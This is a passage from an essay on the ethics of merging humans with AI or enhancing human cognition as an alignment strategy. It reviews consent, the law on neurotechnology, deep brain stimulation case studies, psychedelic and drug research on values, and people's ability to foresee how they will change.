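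These statements weaken the claim that people have no alternative to merging, especially when it comes from Altman, who has long argued for merging. A developer who says that society can set the pace cannot also tell customers that the pace leaves them no choice. But a volunteer cannot set the pace herself, and if governments and companies fail to act, she will have no more control over the danger than a patient has over gangrene. Merging could then be her best option even though humanity as a whole had a better one.

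The companies are in much the same position as Ana and Ben. Constantin reported that OpenAI argued cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, and said a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week delay was also short, only 0.6 per cent of the 20 years that a genetically enhanced child would need to grow up. Yet a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

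Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If Lifland is right, the present proposals are not yet an adequate alternative to merging, though an international agreement could become one. That agreement would also have to cover merger if secret enhancement could give one country a decisive advantage.

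OpenAI's version could even increase the pressure on people to enhance themselves. Its limits on AI are set relative to human abilities, and Constantin reported that they could loosen as those abilities grew. A company that wanted permission to build a more capable AI would then benefit if people became more capable. Someone who got an implant to keep up with machines might help raise the limit on the machines.

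### Choosing for children

A child whose parents selected an embryo for predicted intelligence would not have existed if they had chosen a different embryo. It is therefore hard to say that the selection harmed the child, unless the child's life is not worth living. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason to select the embryo they expect to have the best life. Editing an embryo's genes is different, because the same child would probably have existed without the edit and could complain if it went wrong.

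The augmentation strategy has an unusual purpose, which is for these children to grow up and help solve the alignment problem. Their parents can agree to the selection, but they cannot agree to the career on a child's behalf. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before the children can make them. A gifted child would therefore have to be free to become a cellist instead of a safety researcher.

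That freedom makes the programme larger and riskier. If it needs 1,000 researchers and one in twenty enhanced children chooses the work, it would have to enhance 20,000 children. At the earlier rate of one dangerous person in 100,000, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if only the 1,000 researchers were enhanced. Pressuring the children to do the work would reduce the number needed, but it would give them a good reason to resent everybody else.

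Some people in the industry are also considering implants in early childhood. Tech Times UK's *Meta's AI Boss Is Putting off Parenthood* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, suggested waiting to have children until brain-computer interfaces such as Neuralink's are available. The suggestion relies on young brains being exceptionally adaptable, which might let an infant learn to use a device in ways that an adult could not.

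The same adaptability makes implanting a child harder to justify than implanting an adult. Parents can usually consent to surgery that a child needs, but here they would be consenting to surgery on a healthy child for an advantage that might disappear once other parents did the same. The child could not go back to an earlier way of thinking, because there would not have been one. Reviewers checking whether the device had changed the child's values would have no record from before the operation to compare with. And if the device had helped form those values from the beginning, the adult's later approval would be very weak evidence that the parents had chosen well.

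### The people who do not merge

Most people alive would probably not be among the first to merge, and some would never want to. Adults do not usually need other people's permission to become more capable. They can study law without it, for example, even though a good lawyer can defeat others in court. Requiring unanimous consent would also let one person block an enhancement that helped everyone. But the comparison with studying law fails if enhancement lets a minority rule everyone else or exposes them to a serious risk of catastrophe.

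In *Transhumanism and Neurorights*, Terec-Vlad warns that unequal access could create an upper class of enhanced people. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in a 2013 paper that sufficiently enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than ordinary people. It might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for them, just as many people now accept experiments on animals to find treatments for humans. Agar concluded that creating such beings would be wrong. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which is closer to the small improvements that Yudkowsky and Soares want than to merger.

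Buchanan doubted in 2009 that a higher status than personhood makes sense. He argued that anyone who can understand and act on moral reasons has the same basic worth, however far they exceed that threshold. For example, a person with a brilliant memory has no stronger right to life than a forgetful one. Agar replies that humans may be unable to describe a higher status, just as sheep are unable to describe personhood. This is possible, but anyone could defend almost any claim about superior beings this way, so Buchanan's view seems better supported.

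Even if Buchanan is right, ordinary people might not be much safer. Enhanced people would only have to believe they had a higher status, and they might argue for it very well. They could also take away ordinary people's rights without denying their equal worth. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked in 2009 whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental abilities. The law treats most adults as competent because they can manage the ordinary business of life. If an enhanced majority made contracts, medicine and money too complicated for everyone else, unenhanced adults might no longer be competent to handle them. Enhanced guardians could then decide for them, perhaps with good intentions, as adults now do for children.

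An unenhanced person could lose the power to refuse a merger. If she declined an implant, her guardians might decide that she did not understand what she was refusing. One protection would be to keep the standard of competence at its present level and require institutions to remain usable by people who meet it. The enhanced majority would have to be willing to accept some loss of efficiency.

### Partners in a shared mind

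Linking two human brains requires consent from two people who may later disagree. The technology is at an early stage. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes BrainNet, a 2019 experiment in which two people played a game like Tetris by sending instructions to a third. The two "senders" could see the screen, and a computer read from their brain activity whether to rotate a block. The computer passed their decisions to a "receiver", who could not see whether the block needed rotating, by magnetically stimulating the part of the brain that handles vision.

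The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are a closer, natural example of a shared mind. Their brains are connected at the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. Each can report what the other's eyes see, and Krista reacts when Tatiana eats something Krista dislikes. They still have separate preferences, so two people can share this much without becoming one person.

Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient called Sarah, who exchanges simple thoughts and feelings with her partner through electrodes and implants. Whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, he secretly stimulates her brain to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks. She thinks her feelings have changed naturally. In a deeper merger, one mind might dominate everything the pair said and did, leaving the other "locked out". An outsider who asked whether both were happy would hear the dominant partner's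 answer.

They suggest that the law could require manufacturers to show users exactly how an interface is acting on them and to alert them to unauthorised use. This could make abuse easier to prove than in an ordinary relationship, where controlling words often leave no record. It would help Sarah, who can take off her headband and read the log, but a partner who was locked out would need somebody else to read it.

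Zohny and Savulescu think existing medical ethics can handle shared minds. If two connected people still have separate interests, doctors should protect each person's interests, and if they have become one mind, doctors can treat that mind as one patient. If one partner wants to stay connected and the other wants a "divorce", the one who wants to leave generally has the stronger claim, because nobody should have to share their experiences with another person.

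This is persuasive for partners who are only loosely connected. It is less helpful when doctors cannot tell whether there are one or two minds, which is when they would most need an answer. Separation may also be impossible without serious harm if the partners need both brains to reason or recall their memories. An advance directive to end the merger if one partner's core values changed would have the same weakness as a Ulysses contract, because the changed partner might want to continue, as Zohny and Savulescu acknowledge. Carrying out the directive would also end the merger for the other partner.

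A person merged with an AI system would have a simpler claim to leave if the system had no interests of its own. But the company that ran it would still want to keep her as a customer, and could influence her much as Sarah's partner did. Consent to a merger therefore has to include a way out that neither the other partner nor the company controls.

### What the law requires

No binding global rule settles these questions. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. All 194 member states took part, and UNESCO describes it as the first global standard in the field. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of neurotechnology* reports that the Recommendation covers transparency and consent, protection for children and vulnerable groups, and use outside clinics. UNESCO advises against non-therapeutic use in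 children and young people, which would count against the implants Wang is waiting for.

The Recommendation also urges governments to make national rules against misuse by employers and businesses, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. But Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the Recommendation is not legally binding, so an engineer whose employer demanded an implant would have to rely on her own country's employment law.

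Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court applied it in a case against Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain activity, and ordered the company to delete a former senator's data. The ruling protects people from companies that take their brain data, but the amendment does not settle whether a healthy adult may agree to a merger. It leaves the conditions for that to ordinary legislation.

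Chile's reform grew out of a campaign for "neurorights", proposed human rights for the brain and mind. Terec-Vlad traces them partly to a 2017 article by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to use or refuse technologies that alter one's mind. A later proposal by Rafael Yuste and colleagues adds fair access to mental enhancement. Fair access would help prevent an enhanced upper class, but it would not help Ana and Ben, who both had access from the start. A right to refuse would not help them either, because neither could refuse enhancement without falling behind.

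In *To Be or Not to Be Neuroenhanced?*, Nogueira de Sá Rosas de Castro asks whether the law should limit even voluntary enhancement to protect personal identity, and considers an inalienable right to psychological continuity, which nobody could give up. Such a right could prevent both Ana and Ben from merging and leave them with 3 each. But it would also prevent anyone from choosing a radical change, including a person who had thought about it for years and wanted it for good reasons.

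Rules on medical research matter sooner, because Neuralink hopes to put implants in healthy people within a few years. American regulations do not forbid such trials. The sponsor of a risky implant needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration and from an ethics committee. The committee must find the risks reasonable in relation to any benefits to the participants and the importance of the knowledge gained. A paralysed man who could regain control of a computer has much more to gain from brain surgery than a healthy engineer, so a trial on healthy people would be harder to justify. Researchers must also seek consent in circumstances that minimise coercion and undue influence. European rules on device trials prohibit undue influence. The European Union also has safety requirements for brain stimulators sold without a medical purpose, but they cover only devices that work from outside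 the skull.

Embryo selection falls under separate laws. British clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in statute, mainly to avoid serious medical conditions, and selecting for predicted intelligence is not one of those purposes. The United States has no federal law against it.

Under the American research rules, ethics committees also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. This is sensible for most studies, since a committee of doctors and local residents is poorly placed to predict the future of society. But a committee reviewing the first merger trial would then examine the danger to the volunteer's brain and could not count the danger of starting a race to merge. That second danger would be left to legislators, who have not yet assigned any committee to weigh it.

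## What brain interventions have done to patients and volunteers

Surgeons have implanted stimulating electrodes in the brains of well over 100,000 people, most of them with Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder. These patients agreed to a device that could affect their minds as well as their movements, although they were not trying to merge with a machine. Doctors have recorded what happened to some of them.

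In deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered unit in the chest sends a current through thin electrodes to a small target deep in the brain. Researchers do not fully understand why this helps. One hypothesis is that the current quiets the neurons around the electrode, much as destroying them would, but only while the current is on. Doctors can switch the device off and see how the same person thinks without it.

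### Patients whose wishes changed with the current

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after he received a brain stimulator. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement came back but he could not get out of bed, and no setting avoided both problems.

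A man treated with brain stimulation could leave it off and live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or keep it on and live in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

A competent man had agreed to become incompetent. Unlike the would-be vampire, he had already experienced both conditions, so his choice was probably as well informed as such a choice can be. It was also fairly safe for other people, because the ward could contain the person he became. A volunteer for merger would usually have neither prior experience of being merged nor a place that could contain them afterward.

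His case was extreme. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a 2024 review, reports that doctors can relieve this kind of mania by weakening the current or using a different contact on the electrode.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a stranger change, one that nobody had any reason to treat. Mr B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, developed a preference for Johnny Cash's music after surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and calm, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

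Mr B. had never cared much about music, though he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs for decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he stopped listening to Cash and went back to his old favourites without noticing the change.

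The current probably caused Mr B.'s new taste in music, because his old taste returned whenever the current stopped. Mantione and colleagues could not tell whether it acted directly on his reward system or made him more confident and so more attracted to Cash's heroic image. The change was harmless, but Mr B. neither chose it nor objected to it, and his surgeons had not intended it. A patient whose implant weakened their concern for strangers might not object either.

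In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) want doctors to look for such effects by asking patients about treatment twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. They invent a patient called Ruth, who has bowel cancer and is legally competent whether her stimulator is on or off. With it on, her mood is low and she chooses a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place, but with it off she chooses a harder operation that might remove it.

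If a patient answers differently with her device on and off, doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. They could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or redesign the treatments until she gives the same answer in both. Showing her the reasons seems the most informative, but she still has to judge them with the device either on or off. The comparison can show that the device affects her decision, but not which state she should make it in.

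The test also works only if the effects wear off quickly. Most effects of deep brain stimulation fade within hours, but scarring is permanent, and Meier and D'Sa warn that years of stimulation might make other changes irreversible. Doctors cannot insist on the test when a patient is competent, and switching off a device that treats a psychiatric illness could be dangerous. A merged person who depended on her device for reasoning might have similar grounds for refusing.

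### A device that became part of its owner

An implant can change how people see themselves even if it doesn't stimulate the brain. In an Australian trial, 15 people with severe epilepsy received electrodes that recorded activity on the brain's surface. Software learned each person's warning signs, and a hand-held unit showed the risk of a seizure so they could take medicine or move somewhere safe. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017).

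Four patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One, Patient 6, said that it "became me" and that "with this device I found myself." She slept better, felt less stressed and could take a bath safely. She also said nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues treat this as a possible sign that she had begun to overestimate her abilities. Patient 4 mostly ignored the warnings.

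Patient 3 became depressed. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and the constant beeping and red lights made her feel ill all the time instead of only during seizures.

Six interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the nine recipients who did not take part may have felt differently. But the interviews show that restricting a device to reading from the brain would not be enough to protect its owner's sense of self. This device only read from the brain, and it affected people through what they saw and heard, as an AI assistant on a phone might.

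Patient 6 was Rita Leggett, who later spoke publicly about having to give the device up. The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she lived happily with it for three years. Then in 2013 its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and the implant had to come out. The blog jmason.ie (2024) reproduces part of an article that quotes her telling Gilbert, "I would have done anything to keep it." She also told him that she had never again felt as safe and secure, and years later she still cried about losing it.

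*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses her case to argue that agreeing in advance to have an implant removed may not be enough. A patient can validly agree before surgery that doctors will remove the device when the study ends. But she does not yet know what it is like to depend on the device, and by the end of the study it may have become part of how she acts. Zhao and Lin want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study as a separate decision from having the device removed.

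This argument seems right about consent in Leggett's case, but she also needed somebody with a duty to fund her implant, because a company with no money could not have maintained it. If attachment to a device weakens earlier consent to its removal, though, it also weakens the request of someone who volunteers for a merger and asks friends to take the device out if her values become corrupted. Her corrupted self might be just as attached to it as Leggett was. Rules that protect recipients from losing a device they love would therefore make it harder to protect other people from a recipient whose values have been corrupted.

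### How common such changes are

Striking cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Frederic Gilbert, who had conducted the epilepsy interviews, made this point in a 2018 review with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (DBS is deep brain stimulation). Of the 64 first-hand studies they examined, 43 (67 per cent) did not support a direct link between stimulation and changes in personality, identity or related traits. Only eight (12.5 per cent) provided significant evidence for one, and none of the eight had a control group. The reports of change came from just 168 patients, when about 150,000 people had received the treatment. The three worried that philosophers' speculation might frighten patients away from an operation that would help them.

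*Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes* expresses the same concern about unjustified fear. But other critics objected that the comparison with 150,000 is misleading, because nobody had asked most of those patients whether they had changed. The review also searched for words such as "identity" and "authenticity", whereas a doctor is more likely to write "hypomania" or "adjustment problems". In Gilbert's own interviews with 17 people who had received stimulation for Parkinson's, 47 per cent described some kind of estrangement from themselves. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

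*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, a 2025 study, shows how hard it is to attribute personality changes to brain electrodes. Seventeen patients with stimulators and their close relatives rated in retrospect how the patients' personalities had changed. Eleven of the patients, or 65 per cent, thought they had become less conscientious, and 14 of the relatives thought the patient had become more anxious and emotionally unstable. But among 15 people who had no brain electrodes and instead had a pump that delivers a Parkinson's drug to the gut, 67 per cent also reported becoming less conscientious. The disease itself, or the way people remember life before a major treatment, may explain much of the reported change in both groups.

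Randomised trials would help separate these causes, and *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of them among the main weaknesses of the research. However, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) explains why even a good trial might not be enough. Suppose a patient's tremor disappears and she becomes reckless whenever the current is on, and both effects reverse when it is off. The current may be affecting her judgement, or she may be reckless because she suddenly feels well. To tell the difference, researchers would need a comparison group that recovered just as much without stimulation. They could hardly recruit one, because doctors usually offer stimulation only after everything else has failed.

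Pugh and colleagues accept that the changes are rare but think they matter morally whatever the cause. That is reasonable for a patient deciding about treatment, but the cause matters a great deal for the augmentation strategy. Engineers can move the electrode if stray current corrupts people's judgement, but a better electrode will not help if people become reckless because they have become more able.

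The most reassuring evidence about values comes from *Becoming more oneself?*, for which Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt more like themselves after stimulation, while others found some of their new behaviour alien. According to Pugh and colleagues' summary, the patients did not think the treatment had changed their values. But interviews can reveal only changes that patients notice and are willing to describe, so friends' reports and observed behaviour would be better evidence.

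### The TRICK framework

Even a patient who gave valid consent to an implant may later make decisions that the implant has shaped. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, the philosophers Kiener and Douglas offer a way to assess whether the implant has undermined her autonomy. They understand autonomy as the exercise of the capacity to make and carry out decisions that fit one's own values. TRICK stands for transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics. The first three come from the debate about nudges, such as putting salad at the front of a cafeteria so that more people eat it. Kiener and Douglas test them on two imaginary implants, one that prevents seizures and one that steadies emotions.

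Transparency means that the user knows what the implant is doing. Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing what it does in general from knowing each time it acts. Maya, an imaginary scientist with epilepsy, finds seizure warnings so frightening that she tells her device to act silently. Patient 3 might have benefited from the same option. Kiener and Douglas therefore consider the general knowledge more important, and would tell users about each action only when it helps. If a merged person's device contained an AI system that kept learning, she might lack even the general knowledge, since the device's maker might not know what the system had learned to do.

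An implant can also make its user less rational. Robert, who has bipolar disorder, is considering a stressful job far from his family and therapist. His implant calms him each time he starts to feel anxious about it, so he doesn't recognize the anxiety as a warning. He accepts the job, and his health suffers. But a temporary loss of rationality can make someone more autonomous in the long run. Taylor, who has been through a trauma, uses the same kind of implant to suppress distressing emotions for a while so that therapy can work.

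Influence that is hard to resist is another warning sign, though not a reliable one. When Alex is close to a seizure, his device makes him feel so tired that he stops studying. He can hardly resist, but the device is helping him stay well, which is what he wants.

Consent kinetics concerns how an implant affects its user's decision to continue or withdraw consent. In one story, a pianist named Victor has an implant that controls his bipolar disorder but takes away his passion for music. The implant then begins to damage his dexterity. Other treatments would spare his hands, but he keeps the implant because he no longer cares about playing. In another version, he stops taking a drug for a hand tremor because he no longer minds being unable to play.

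Victor could pass any ordinary test of competence in either case. Kiener and Douglas still think it would be reckless for his doctors to simply accept his decision. They recommend several discussions over time, or weakening or pausing the implant while he decides. He could also have made a kind of advance directive before the operation, saying how doctors should treat his later consent.

This is the most useful part of the framework, because ordinary consent law pays little attention to where a competent patient's wishes came from. It could also be unfair to people with implants. Many pianists who have no implant lose interest in music, and they can give it up without first attending several meetings. Meier and D'Sa insist that having a stimulator is not enough to cast doubt on a patient's competence. A sensible compromise would be to require extra discussion only when the decision is serious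 and the implant could plausibly have caused the change in the patient's wishes.

Kiener and Douglas do not say how to weigh the four considerations against each other, and they admit that the first three sometimes give the wrong answer. Their framework also addresses the user's autonomy but not other people's safety. An enhanced person could understand her implant, reason well, be able to resist it and freely renew her consent, and still decide that unenhanced people do not matter.

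### What current interfaces do

The brain-computer interfaces that inspire talk of merger affect the mind much less than deep brain stimulators can. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, and before the implant he operated a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. Vance reports that Arbaugh heard about the trial from a half-drunk friend, and that Arbaugh's main worry about the surgery was how much it would hurt his mother if it went wrong.

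Arbaugh wanted to play video games and use a computer easily again. He also wanted to help other disabled people and liked the idea of becoming a cyborg. He felt that he took resources from his family and gave "nothing out". He accepted that the first implant would, by definition, be the worst the company ever made. His reasons for consenting seem good, but they depended heavily on his paralysis, and most would not apply to a healthy engineer.

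One Neuralink patient's implant reads his intended movements through 1,024 electrodes. Within weeks of the operation, about 85 per cent of the electrode threads had pulled out of his brain, and he cried at the thought of losing the control he had just gained. Neuralink changed the software, and his control recovered and then improved. A maker's ability to alter an implant after surgery is a risk to its owner, but here it restored the benefit he had consented to.

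With his Neuralink implant, Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second on a cursor test, a record at the time. Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant was therefore a good substitute for a hand, but it was much slower than speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. It also doesn't make him better at choosing chess moves, since he works out each move himself and uses the implant only to carry it out.

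The best speech interfaces also replace a lost ability. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant decoded the movements he was trying to make with his mouth and throat. It identified 97.5 per cent of his words correctly at about 32 words a minute, though people usually talk several times faster.

More people are receiving implants of this kind. Neuralink reported 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. Zhao and Lin report that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive interface for ordinary clinical use. The device helps people with paralysis recover hand function, and its electrodes rest on the brain's outer covering.

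AI helps Arbaugh's device decode his intended movements, and he can use the cursor to open a chatbot like anyone else. Neither gives an AI system a part in his thinking, so Vance exaggerates when he describes Arbaugh as having AI "fused right into his brain".

### Drugs and magnetic pulses

Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid one problem with the patient studies, because the volunteers are not recovering from an illness. Researchers can also choose who receives the real treatment. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports an experiment in which Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 24 people a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of the brain chemical serotonin. At other sessions the same people took a different drug or a placebo.

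The volunteers considered dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. After taking citalopram, they were more likely to say the harmful act was forbidden, but only when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid, such as pushing a man in front of a train to stop it from hitting five people. They also played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. After taking citalopram, they rejected fewer unfair offers. Both effects were stronger in volunteers who scored high on empathy.

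This shows that a common drug can shift moral judgement, though it isn't clear that the shift is an improvement. Refusing to kill one person to save five is admirable on some moral theories and a mistake on others. Someone who accepts unfair offers may be kind, or may be easier to exploit. A volunteer who hoped a drug would make her more moral would first have to decide which moral view it should move her towards.

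Crockett and other colleagues supported the general finding in 2015, though their task was too different for this to count as a direct replication. After taking citalopram or a placebo, 89 people could give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. With the placebo, people gave up about 35p to prevent each shock to themselves and 44p to prevent one to the stranger. With citalopram, they gave up 60p and 73p, increases of about 70 and 65 per cent. The drug seems to have made them dislike pain more, whoever would feel it, rather than making them more generous.

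In a study also published in 2010, Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to change a different kind of judgement. In one of their stories, Grace puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. She believes it is poison, but it is sugar, and the friend is fine. Most people condemn Grace because of what she meant to do. When the pulses disrupted the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that helps people think about what others believe, volunteers relied a little less on intentions and a little more on outcomes. They judged failed attempts to harm people as more permissible than they did after stimulation of a nearby area.

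The first experiment had eight participants, who received 25 minutes of pulses before the stories. The second had 12, who received half-second bursts as they made each judgement. Samples this small can reliably detect only large effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change within the same people, a study needs an average change of about 1.2 standard deviations with eight volunteers, 0.9 with 12 and 0.6 with Crockett's 24. Studies this small that do find an effect are likely to overestimate its size. In 2015, Roberta Sellaro and colleagues passed a weak electrical current through the same region and altered judgements of accidental harm. Their result is consistent with the idea that the region matters for judging intentions, but their study did not repeat Young's test or confirm the size of Young's effect.

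The effects of the drug and the pulses also wore off within hours. Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, is more relevant to lasting changes in values. In a 2006 experiment by Roland Griffiths and colleagues, 36 people who had never taken a hallucinogen received a high dose of psilocybin in one session and a stimulant in another. Fourteen months later, 58 per cent ranked the psilocybin session among the five most personally meaningful experiences of their lives. They had volunteered knowing they might receive a hallucinogen, and all of them already took part in religious or spiritual activities, so other people might react differently.

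Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Griffiths then studied personality in 52 volunteers from such experiments. Openness, a trait that includes imagination and interest in new ideas, increased in the 30 who had a full mystical experience and remained higher more than a year later. A later trial weakened the case that this effect is specific to psilocybin. In that trial, 30 people with depression received psilocybin and 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram. Brandon Weiss and colleagues reported that openness rose in both groups and that no personality change differed significantly between them. Recovering from depression may have caused much of the increase in openness.

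Evidence about beliefs and political values is mixed too. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 800 people before and after they used a psychedelic. On average, those who replied moved away from the view that everything is physical, and the change lasted at least six months. But Sandeep Nayak and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people who planned to take psilocybin and found little or no change in such beliefs or in belief in God. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris (2018) found that authoritarian political views had weakened in seven patients a week after psilocybin treatment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after 7 to 12 months.

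People can usually tell whether they have taken a strong psychedelic, so their expectations may produce some of the effects. Many participants also dropped out before the surveys ended, and those who felt transformed may have been more likely to reply. A single dose can leave people with an experience they value for years, but it is much less certain that it reliably changes their values. None of these experiments made anyone more intelligent.

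### From small changes to a large enhancement

A case report such as Mr B.'s can show that a change is possible, and switching the device off can help show what caused it. Interviews can reveal effects that nobody thought to measure. A randomised experiment can show that a drug or a magnetic pulse alters a judgement on average. None of these designs can show what a large increase in ability would do to a person's values, because none of the people studied had one.

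Studying more of the same patients would not solve this. If researchers had followed all 21 Neuralink participants and found that nobody's values had become corrupted, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below about 13 per cent. In the illustrative calculation for a volunteer, the risk had to be below 4 per cent if a corrupted merged person could cause as much harm as a hostile AI. To establish that with the same confidence, researchers would need to follow 74 participants and find no corruption in any of them. Even then, the figure would apply only to people who move cursors with their thoughts.

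Pugh and colleagues could not find a comparison group for stimulation, and finding one for enhancement would be even harder. To learn whether the device or great ability itself had corrupted users, researchers would have to compare them with people who had become equally able without the device, and there are none. Researchers also cannot randomly assign healthy people to a large enhancement today, because no device or drug produces one. Even if they began with small gains and increased them gradually, the results from each stage would leave the next one uncertain, because larger gains may affect people differently.

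## What surveys and interviews show about foreseeing one's own change

Nobody has yet had a large cognitive enhancement, so researchers have to ask people what they imagine it would be like, how much they expect to change and whether they would accept a device. Someone who is very willing to have an implant may still be quite wrong about how it would change them.

### Picturing an enhanced self

In *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, Tubig and Klein (2024) describe interviews with people who had a parent, sibling or child with dementia and were at risk of it themselves. The interviewees watched short videos about imaginary brain devices. One was a "memory device" that would use implanted electrodes to improve short-term memory, so that its owner could remember a long shopping list or many appointments without a written list or calendar. The narrator asked viewers to suppose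 their memory would be better than ever, and perhaps better than that of anyone they knew. The interviewers then asked the interviewees what they thought of the device and whether it would improve their lives.

Most participants could discuss the ethics of such devices in general, but some struggled to say how they would experience one themselves. Several asked for details, such as whether the extra memories would last beyond a day. Others compared the devices to pacemakers and hearing aids, or to the glasses in science-fiction films that identify whoever is approaching. One person liked the idea of getting back the mind they had at 20, but said of anything beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like."

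Tubig and Klein consider two explanations. The videos may have contained too little information, and a fuller account of how memory works or better examples from daily life might have helped. Or enhancement may be a transformative experience in Paul's sense, so that no description would have been enough. They take the second possibility seriously because people imagine new states by drawing on past experiences, and nobody has experienced such enhancement.

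The interviews cannot show which explanation is right, because everyone struggled with the same kind of short description. The memory device is also a weak example of a radically new experience. People can already keep track of a long shopping list by writing it down, and remembering it instead does not sound as foreign as becoming a vampire. Kind's suggestion that people are out of practice at imagining such things fits at least as well. Researchers could test this by giving some interviewees a richer description and a week to think about it. If they still could not imagine the change, the second explanation would look stronger.

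People can picture recovering an ability they used to have, as in the remark about being 20 again, and most current implant recipients are trying to recover one. Their confidence about what they want is therefore a poor guide to how well a healthy volunteer could foresee life with abilities she has never had.

In *Cognitive Enhancement and Transformative Experience*, a poster about the same interviews, Tubig and Klein explain why they still value what the relatives say. The relatives have spent time with a family member who was changing mentally and cared about what was happening, so they may notice things about memory and thought that other people overlook. This seems right, but they have seen only decline, and only from the outside, so they cannot say what it is like to gain an ability. They do know what it is like to wonder whether a parent is still the same person. If a volunteer who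 merged with a machine had asked her friends to watch for changes in her, they would need that knowledge.

### Predicting how much one's values will change

Even people who can easily picture the future may underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Most joined through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

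In the study of values, 2,717 adults, 82 per cent of them women, rated how important ten values were to them, including success, security and pleasure. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, such as 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds, so that each comparison covered the same ten years of life.

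At every age, people predicted less change in themselves than people ten years older remembered. The standardised effect was 0.46, meaning that the two groups' average answers were a large distance apart, about 0.9 standard deviations. This was roughly three times the gap for personality. The gap was smaller among older people but still substantial in those over 50.

The older people may have misremembered how much they had changed. To check this for personality, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They expressed stability as a correlation, where 1 would mean no change at all. The correlation was 0.52 in the survey, compared with 0.51 based on their own participants' memories and 0.65 based on the predictions. So people seem to have remembered about the right amount of change on average, but predicted too little.

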